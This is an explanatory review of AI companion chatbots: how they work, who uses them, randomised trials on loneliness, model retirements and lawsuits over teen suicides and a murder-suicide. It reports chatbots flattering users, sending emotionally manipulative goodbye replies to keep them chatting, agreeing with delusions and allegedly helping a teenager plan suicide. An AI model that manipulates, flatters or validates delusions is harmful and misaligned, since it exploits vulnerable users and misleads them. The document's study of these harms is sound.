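Wikipedia depends on volunteers to check new articles, and a generated article can contain dozens of claims that each need a source. Since August 2025, the English edition has let administrators quickly delete articles that show clear signs of unreviewed AI output, such as invented references or a chatbot's message to its user left in the text. Editors no longer have to disprove these articles claim by claim. But a newcomer who carelessly leaves one chatbot message in an otherwise accurate article may lose the whole article.

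Within companies, people call polished but inadequate generated work "workslop". Suppose an employee saves an hour by having a chatbot write a report, and three colleagues then each spend half an hour working out what it means and correcting it. The company has lost half an hour, though the employee's output appears to have risen. Unlike the curl project, the colleagues usually cannot refuse submissions for a month. But the company pays for both the writing and the checking, so it has a reason to make the sender responsible for errors.

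### Suspicion of human authors

Book buyers have to do some of the checking themselves, because Amazon asks people who self-publish to disclose AI-generated content but does not show customers the answers. In February and March 2026, Dibia collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model flagged 38 of the reviews (4.4%) as expressing suspicion that AI had written the book. For books about generative AI the share was 35% (13 of 37), while no other category exceeded 6%.

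Two reviewers certainly made false accusations, because they blamed AI for books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Most of the books were newer, so their publication dates could not reveal similar mistakes. Of the 36 reviews that closer reading confirmed were accusations, seven offered no evidence.

A book's subject also seems to affect whether readers blame AI for its faults. Among reviews that strongly criticised a book as shallow, 13.0% also expressed suspicion of AI when the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% when it was about gardening, American history or self-help. Books about AI may contain more generated text, or their subject may put the idea in readers' minds. Dibia's data cannot show which explanation is right, but if it is the second, readers are being unfair to people who write their own books about AI.

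The accusations had no visible effect on sales rank. Books that drew accusations had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7.0 for the others. But the sample included only bestsellers, so it would miss any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

An author cannot easily disprove a false accusation. Dibia cites research in which leading detectors flagged 97% of literary text generated from simple prompts but only 3% of text from a model trained further on a particular author's books. A detector's failure to flag a novel would therefore not prove that a person wrote it. Dibia suggests that marketplaces look for several independent accusations against the same book, supported by concrete evidence such as a non-existent author or generated pictures. Eight of the 78 books drew two or more accusations, and only four of those eight had such evidence.

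## How do companion chatbots work, and who uses them?

Many people knowingly choose to talk to a machine for company. A third of the young people in a 2026 Gallup survey had used AI as a companion. Among American adults who use chatbots for company, far more use ChatGPT than an app sold as a companion.

### What makes a chatbot feel like company

A companion usually has a persona. On Character.AI, users can talk to characters that other people have made, including romantic partners, mentors and therapists, or create their own by giving it a name, a personality and rules of behaviour. The app adds this description to the language model's input, and the model writes its replies in character. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) argues that a consistent persona lets users predict how a companion will react, which allows trust to form.

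A language model doesn't retain a conversation after it ends, so companion apps store notes or old messages and add the relevant ones to the model's input next time. If someone mentions an exam on Monday, the chatbot can ask about it on Friday. This can feel like being cared about, although the app has only retrieved stored text. The stored history also makes it harder to leave for a competing app, which wouldn't have it.

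Sympathetic replies encourage people to confide in a companion chatbot, and what they share gives the app more personal material to bring up later. The chatbot is also available when friends are asleep, and it never needs support in return. Some apps also start conversations. If a user hasn't written for a few days, for example, an app can have the model write a message and send it as a phone notification. The notification looks like a text from a friend, so ignoring it may feel rude.

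General assistants now offer most of these features, and people move between practical and emotional use. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that 14 of 15 Replika users mainly wanted companionship, but about half also used the app for tasks such as writing. About a third of the ChatGPT users used it mainly for work but had come to find emotional support in it. One of them, a 23-year-old man, began confiding in it when he felt lonely after moving to a new city.

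### Flattery and paid intimacy

Sycophancy may strengthen attachment, because a companion that always agrees never makes its user feel foolish or wrong. This sycophancy comes partly from how developers train chatbots. They ask people which of two answers is better, and train a second model to predict those choices and score new answers. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

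This process can turn a slight preference for flattery into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. In an idealised version of the standard method, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly the developer holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that used to flatter half the time would do so about 98% of the time, even though raters preferred the other answer in 40% of cases. Real training is messier, and developers can reward honesty as well.

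In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model overly flattering or agreeable (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Many users protested when OpenAI later removed GPT-4o altogether, which fits the idea that flattery makes users attached to a chatbot. But they also praised its warmth and creativity, and a chatbot can be warm without agreeing with everything. To separate the effects of warmth and agreement, researchers would have to vary how often a chatbot agrees while keeping its tone the same.

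Companies can also charge for romantic features. When De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied Replika, basic chat was free, but a subscription that let users make their companion a partner or spouse cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Roughly half of users were in romantic relationships with their companions. Replika therefore had a financial reason to encourage romance. Apps that show advertisements earn more when conversations last longer.

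### What happens when a user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when someone wants to leave. GPT-4o played the user and sent a scripted goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

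One study found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. It found none in those of Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The widely quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31.2%.

To measure the effect of such replies, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered each participant with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and the participant could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

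| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | not applicable | 0.23 | 16 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Hints at something left to say | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretends to restrain the user | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |

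Another 3% of the apps' manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, a tactic the experiment did not test. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they were enjoying it. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants kept writing, and in 75.4% of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many kept writing out of politeness. The experiment did not test a harmless question, such as one about the user's evening plans, which might also have kept people longer than a plain farewell. It therefore can't show how much of the effect came from emotional pressure.

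The audit also doesn't show that companies designed these replies. The most effective tactic, hinting at something left to say, was only the fourth most common, which would be surprising if companies had tuned their apps to prolong conversations. Models may have picked up clingy farewells from human writing, and some of the characters tested may have been written to be possessive. But a company that profits from longer conversations has little reason to fix the problem, though Flourish's result suggests that it can be avoided. Intent may matter more in the lawsuits over companion design than to users trying to end a conversation.

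### How many people use AI for company?

The Gallup survey covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Most companion users therefore had such a friendship. Even if everyone without one had used AI as a companion, they would make up only about 7 of every 33 companion users.

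People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup warns that its survey cannot show what caused the link. Opinions of these friendships varied widely by country. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated theirs as high quality, compared with 12% of Poles.

Younger children use chatbots too, although the most popular ones officially require users to be at least 13. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) presents a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, including 36% of 9-year-olds. These figures include use for homework help, so the share using AI for company must be smaller. Chatterjee's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that children say they also use chatbots when stressed, lonely or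 anxious.

A May 2026 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots. Of this group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI, while 38% said they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer talk to AI (Shimabukuro, 2026). That 38% is about one in ten of all American adult internet users, which may be a better measure of attachment than the 27%.

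Figures from company logs are much lower. According to ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support*, Anthropic analysed about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude in 2025 and found that 2.9% were driven by emotional or psychological needs, including requests for personal advice. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

Survey and log figures can differ this much and both be correct, because surveys measure the share of people who use chatbots for company, while logs measure the share of conversations. Suppose 100 people each have 260 conversations with a chatbot in six months, and 33 of them use it for company in four conversations each. A survey would find that 33% had used it as a companion, while the logs would show companionship in 132 of 26,000 conversations, or 0.5%.

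Estimates of companionship use also depend on the product studied and on whether researchers count conversations or individual turns. Many people use Claude for work, and its logs do not cover companion apps. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants treated ChatGPT as a companion in 14.2% of conversation turns. Counting turns gives more weight to long emotional conversations. Giving a whole conversation a single label can also miss a change of purpose. Anthropic noticed that long coaching or counselling sessions occasionally became companionship, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025).

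The share of users who appear to use chatbots for companionship depends on how it is measured. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one companion-like conversation, though a single romantic scene was enough to count, even if the user saw it as fiction.

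### What users say they gain

People often value being able to speak to companion chatbots without fear of judgement. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 users for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. The users described emotional validation, a safe place to express themselves and a chance to practise social skills. Some also worried about relying on the chatbot too much or withdrawing from other people.

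In a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, according to Marianas Variety's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*. The figure was 68% for friends and 37% for psychologists. Some young people may therefore be using a chatbot in place of a professional they would not have approached, rather than in place of a friend.

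Some attachments are much stronger. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues asked 101 Replika users from Reddit communities to rate their relationships. On average, they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. These users were enthusiasts, and they felt about as close to their colleagues as to apps and brands, so they were probably more isolated than most people. Such accounts show what users value, but not whether companions relieve loneliness over time. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week French experiment with 12,365 adults in which chatbot conversations increased loneliness.

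### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

People who are attached to a chatbot can lose it through a business decision. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, the company removed erotic roleplay worldwide. Companions that had responded to sexual messages now answered "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak and rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

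De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 after it, or from about 25% to 38% of all posts, while positive posts rose from 24 a day to 60. The researchers found no such rise at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update, so the change very probably caused it. But upset people are more likely to post, so the figures do not show how a typical user felt. In March the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

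When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users grieved as if someone had died and others tried to recreate their companion on another service, according to research cited in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026).

General assistants can provoke the same reaction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company restored the old model within days. Lai studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% and of dependence on the model for work in 13%. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are evidence of what the protesters cared about but not of how many users agreed with them.

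OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The company also said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the warmer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so anyone who had moved to that model had to adjust again within a month.

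When a model is replaced, the behaviour users miss may be what made them dependent, so keeping every old model would not solve the problem. Wu notes that OpenAI presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Some users felt they had lost a friend. Longer notice and a way to export memories would make the change easier, but users who want the old flattery back will still dislike a more honest model.

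## Do companion chatbots relieve loneliness or deepen it?

People usually feel less lonely straight after talking to a companion chatbot. Most randomised trials that ran for several weeks have found no lasting benefit, and the largest found that daily personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. Studies that followed users for a year link heavier use with lower well-being, but they cannot show that the chatbots caused it.

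### Why lonely users prove little

Surveys regularly find that people who use AI for company are lonelier than other people, as Gallup did among young people. In France, the research institute CRÉDOC found that 40% of people who use AI this way always or often feel lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else. But lonely people have more reason to try a chatbot, so this gap could appear even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness or reduced it.

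Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and 100 people start using a companion chatbot. The table shows three such towns where the chatbot has very different effects.

| | Chatbot relieves loneliness | Chatbot has no effect | Chatbot causes loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely users before they started | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Change due to the chatbot | 10 fewer | none | 10 more |
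| Lonely users at the time of the survey | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Lonely people among the 900 non-users | 17% | 18% | 19% |

Surveys of the three towns would give almost the same result, close to the French one, but a randomised trial could distinguish between the towns. In the first town, the chatbot helps one lonely user in five, yet its users are still more than twice as likely to be lonely as their neighbours.

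### Relief after one conversation

The best evidence for a benefit comes from experiments lasting minutes. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people how lonely they felt before and after a single session. Some talked to an AI companion, while others talked to a person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. People also underestimated how much the companion would help, so some who might benefit may never try one.

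A chatbot's effect on loneliness seems to depend on what it says. In a further experiment, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a chatbot designed to be useless did not affect loneliness, a helpful but unsympathetic one reduced it slightly, and a friendly, empathetic one had the largest effect after 15 minutes. The researchers attribute this mainly to users feeling heard, and less to how competently the chatbot handled the conversation.

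They also had people talk to a companion every day for a week, and found that this consistently reduced loneliness. In To Vima, De Freitas puts the average fall at 16 points among about 1,100 people. People who answer the same question before and after a chat may guess that the researchers hope for an improvement. To check for this, the team ran another experiment in which they asked about loneliness only afterwards, and the companion still appeared to help.

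None of this shows that the relief lasts. Someone can feel less lonely after a pleasant conversation but wake up the next morning as lonely as before.

How a chatbot compares with a person also depends on which one the user wanted. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather tell an AI or a stranger about a recent emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, those who preferred the AI and got it rated the conversation clearly better than people who talked to a stranger. Those who preferred a human but got the AI mostly did not. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic for both groups, so the difference probably lay in how people received them.

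### Two or three weeks

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to spend two weeks texting another new student they didn't know, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. They designed Sam as an ideal supportive friend that listened, validated feelings and checked in. Students in both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*.

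Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot Sam, the same as in the journal group (The Star's *Lonely?* (2026)). Yet UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li suggests that chats with Sam lacked the chance to give support as well as receive it, since students were more likely to respond in kind to a person.

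Another possible explanation is that texting the same student for two weeks can start a friendship. Freeland Fisher notes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that 33% of the students with a human partner kept texting after the trial, compared with 14% of those with Sam. A new friend can reduce loneliness between messages, for instance by sitting with the student in a lecture.

The trial's evidence that a person helped more than Sam did is stronger than its evidence that Sam had no effect. With about 100 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of at least about a quarter of a standard deviation between Sam and the journal, even if loneliness scores were fairly stable. The researchers say their results do not show that chatbots are harmful.

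*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and community. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

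This trial also gives a reason to be cautious about users' own accounts. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day), but they did not score reliably higher on the social health questionnaire. They may have noticed benefits the questionnaire missed, or they may have liked Replika and credited it with more than it had done. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a moderate effect on loneliness.

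### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The analysis covered 981 people and more than 300,000 messages.

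The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice ended the month-long study less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, at least at low levels of use. The revised version, also from 2025, reports no significant effect of any assigned condition on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

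The two versions differ because the first adjusted for how long each person spent chatting and the revised analysis did not. Adjusting for time does not necessarily make the comparison fairer, because the assigned condition changed how long people chatted. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while people with the expressive voice averaged 6.16.

Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness but makes everyone chat two minutes longer, and lonely people always chat two minutes longer than others. Lonely people then chat for six minutes with text and eight with voice, while others chat for four minutes with text and six with voice. If researchers compare only people who chatted for six minutes, all the text users are lonely and none of the voice users are, so voice wrongly appears to reduce loneliness. The revised analysis avoids this error by comparing the groups as the researchers assigned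 them.

In both versions, people who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. The amount of use was not randomly assigned, so self-selection could explain the whole pattern. A bad month, for example, might have led someone to chat for longer.

In a second study alongside the trial, OpenAI's researchers used software to analyse almost 40 million real ChatGPT conversations, according to The Star's *Generative AI* (2025). They checked the accuracy of the software's labels against users' survey answers (*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*). Heavier use again went with more loneliness and dependence. The number of conversations makes the estimate of that link more precise, but it doesn't rule out self-selection.

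The trial cannot show whether ChatGPT raised or lowered loneliness overall, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did time spent with other people, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both.

Shi and colleagues later used the same trial to examine whom people wanted to talk to about personal issues. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human.

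| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

These results suggest that confiding in an AI makes people more willing to do so again and less inclined to turn to a person. Daily use of ChatGPT alone did not have that effect. But the groups already differed before the trial began. The gap between 31.6% and 20.2% is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of about 330, and the analysis kept only 981 of the 2,539 people who had enrolled, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. They also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.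 In the revised analysis by Fang and colleagues, people assigned to personal topics did not spend significantly less time with others.

### Do warmer chatbots help more?

If warmth relieves loneliness in a 15-minute session, a month with a warmer chatbot might do more good than a month with a colder one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this by adjusting the internal calculations of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. They made five versions on a scale from −1, which was formal and avoided any relationship with the user, to +1, which told jokes, claimed feelings and tried to build a bond, with the unaltered model at 0.

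In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional topics or British politics. After a month, users' social health, a score based on loneliness and social connection, was about the same whether their version sought a relationship or avoided one. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10, which rules out all but a small benefit from the relationship-seeking versions. The difference in emotional health, a score based on depression, anxiety and general well-being, was 0.00.

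The warmer versions did increase attachment. Their users scored six points higher out of 100 on sadness at the end of conversations, and nearly six points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. Users at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap had narrowed to four points by the twentieth conversation.

Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to dependence, in which someone comes to want a thing more while enjoying it less. They found it in 23% of participants, but that figure describes the direction of two trends over a month, not a clinical condition, and some people would show the pattern by chance. Comparing randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one extra person developed the pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, and about one for every 11 when the warmer version also came with emotional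 topics.

Attachment and appeal both peaked at a warmth of about +0.5, and the most intense version put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, fairly close to the peak. A company that chose between versions by asking users after one conversation would overestimate how much those users would enjoy the warmer one a month later.

The topic had a small effect of its own. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. The political conversations may have done some good, rather than the emotional ones doing harm. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, people who had emotional conversations for a month were no better or worse off, while those who discussed politics were better off. But Kirk and colleagues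 did not randomly assign people between the one-conversation group and the month-long trial, so this comparison is less reliable.

### The French trial

A trial needs a comparison group that carries on as usual to show whether confiding in AI makes people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one conversation a day about personal matters with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The comparison group received no such instruction.

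The people who had the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the comparison group. They also reported more depressed feelings and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov reports that they spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they enjoyed the conversations. The change in dinners is helpful evidence because it concerns behavior. Someone who dislikes the idea of AI friendship might report feeling lonelier but is less likely to miscount dinners, although these were also self-reported.

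The researchers' plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), set out opposing possibilities in advance. Talking through problems with a chatbot might help people cope and encourage them to see others, or it might replace human company and lead them to dwell on their troubles. The plan also suggested that an AI might side with its user in a conflict, which would strengthen a grievance instead of helping to repair the relationship. That would be a social harm of sycophancy. The results fit the pessimistic possibilities, but they do not show which one was responsible.

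They also do not show that AI was essential to the harm. People in the comparison group did not have to reflect on their personal lives every day. If dwelling on problems caused the harm, keeping a daily diary might have caused it too. The students who kept a journal in the trial by Li and colleagues did not become lonelier, but they wrote only one sentence a day.

The trial's size makes the harm more credible, but doesn't mean the harm is large. The researchers planned for 8,000 people to finish, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations, which few people would notice in themselves. Fang and colleagues assigned about 330 people to each type of topic, so they could reliably detect only differences in loneliness of roughly 0.1 standard deviations or more. A small harm from personal conversations could therefore appear in the French trial but not in theirs.

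### Following users for months

Few trials last longer than a month. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a longer one with a more hopeful result. Researchers randomly assigned students to a structured programme with Replika or to a comparison group with access to counselling and mental health events. The programme included deep conversations, regular reports of the students' emotional state and psychological assessments by the chatbot. The groups were about equally lonely at the start, but the Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. It is hard to say how much of this came from the chatbot's company and how much from regular exercises in reflection.

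In most other long studies, researchers only observe how people choose to use chatbots, but they can still check which change comes first. If loneliness tends to rise after people start using chatbots more, that suggests harm. If use tends to rise after people become lonely, that suggests self-selection.

Folk and Dunn, in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later change in connection. The headline of Hedrih (2026), *Turning to chatbots when lonely may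 exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports the first result, which is less secure than the second because it depends on one question.

Chatbots may affect passing feelings of isolation without changing the relationships that the broader measure captures. Even when chatbot use precedes loneliness, it may not be the cause. Someone whose marriage is failing might turn to a chatbot in March and feel lonelier by June because the marriage has ended.

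Committed users may respond differently from people whom researchers ask to chat. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app more intensely at the start were more likely to still be using it a year later, used it more for companionship and confided in it more. This held even after allowing for how much they had used it for companionship at the start, so for some people companionship may grow out of habit.

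People who were still heavy users a year later had somewhat lower well-being, and the researchers attribute most of this to spending less time with other people. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, which accounted for a very small difference in well-being, about 0.02 standard deviations. Use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later.

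Zhang and colleagues describe this as displacement, meaning that chatbots take up time people would otherwise have spent together. Their data fit that account, but only the second survey asked about time with other people, so the researchers cannot tell whether users saw less of their friends because of the chatbot or turned to the chatbot because they had lost touch with their friends. The study also lost 743 people, and heavier users and people with higher well-being were more likely to drop out. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they still cannot know what happened to the people who left.

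Yuan and colleagues, who interviewed the 15 companion users described earlier, also compared changes in users' Reddit posts with changes in the posts of similar people who did not use companions. Users came to write more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but also expressed more emotion and focused more on other people. Matching can make the two groups alike only in ways that their posts reveal, so it could miss a private crisis that led someone both to download Replika and to write about being lonely.

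### Which results really conflict?

A chatbot can relieve loneliness after each conversation and still make someone lonelier over a month. Suppose an evening chat lowers a person's loneliness by 16 points out of 100, but only for an hour. Averaged over 16 waking hours, the chat lowers their loneliness by one point. If the habit also leads them to see friends less often, and this raises their loneliness by two points all day, they will be one point lonelier on average. They will still feel better after every chat, and may sincerely recommend the app to others. De Freitas and colleagues would observe the relief after each chat, and Fréget and colleagues would observe the overall increase in loneliness.

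The studies that compare chatbots with people are also more consistent than they first appear. In the 15-minute experiment, the human was a stranger, but over two weeks a fellow student could become a friend. A chatbot can therefore match a stranger for 15 minutes and still be a poor substitute for getting to know someone. For people with nobody to text, though, the relevant comparison is with no conversation at all.

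Most of these trials include few such people. About 70% of participants in Fang and colleagues' trial had never used a companion chatbot, and the student trial enrolled new university students, who are surrounded by potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, thinks companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as older adults. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older people used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but this is hard to interpret without a comparison group. The results from Shi and colleagues also suggest that people who want to talk to an AI get more from it than people who have to. A trial that assigns chatbots to the general public could miss a benefit to a small group of willing, isolated users.

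Separating the studies this way does not explain every difference. The French trial found harm after a month, while the trial of a structured Replika programme found a benefit at the same point and for months afterwards. Both randomly assigned people, so self-selection cannot easily explain the disagreement. The French participants were adults of all ages who chose their own AI tool and talked about any personal matters they liked. The students in the Replika trial used one companion app and followed a plan. Guingrich and Graziano found no effect when people used Replika without a plan, which hints that the structure mattered more than the app, but their trial was small and lasted only three weeks.

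## What severe harms are blamed on chatbots, and how has the law responded?

Families and state governments have sued chatbot companies over suicides, a killing and episodes of psychosis. The loneliness trials provide little evidence about such cases, because a product can be dangerous to a few people even if it leaves most unharmed. Chat logs show that some chatbots discussed suicide at length with teenagers and agreed with users' delusions. No ruling so far in the cases below decides whether a chatbot caused a death, but lawmakers have already acted.

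### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and had not responded properly when he wrote about suicide. Messages in her complaint show that he raised suicide with the character and that it professed love for him, but they cannot establish what he would have done without the app. He had already been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

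Character.AI expressed sorrow, added protections and, in November 2025, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. Google said it had no part in designing or running the app. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed, finding only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four other cases, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. There was no trial, so no court ruled on whether the app contributed to Setzer's death.

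Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. According to a statement by California State Senate members, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in his chats, six times more than he did.

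OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts before he used the product and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Both counts could be right, because the 1,275 mentions of suicide could include many referrals to a crisis line, many messages encouraging suicide, or both. Even a hundred referrals would not make up for one message that talked him out of telling his mother. Only a close reading of the logs can settle what ChatGPT's messages encouraged him to do, and the case is still pending. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

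In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut. He had posted videos of conversations in which ChatGPT agreed with his suspicions that people were plotting against him. His family alleges that these exchanges fed his delusions in the weeks before the deaths. In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to throw out a suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had argued that the family was already suing over the same deaths in a California state court. Seeborg rejected that argument and did not address how ChatGPT had affected Soelberg.

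### What clinicians have reported

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds despite clear evidence against it. It is a common symptom of psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality, and of mania, a period of abnormally high energy and little sleep. Newspapers use the phrase "AI psychosis" for delusions that develop during heavy chatbot use, but it is not a diagnosis.

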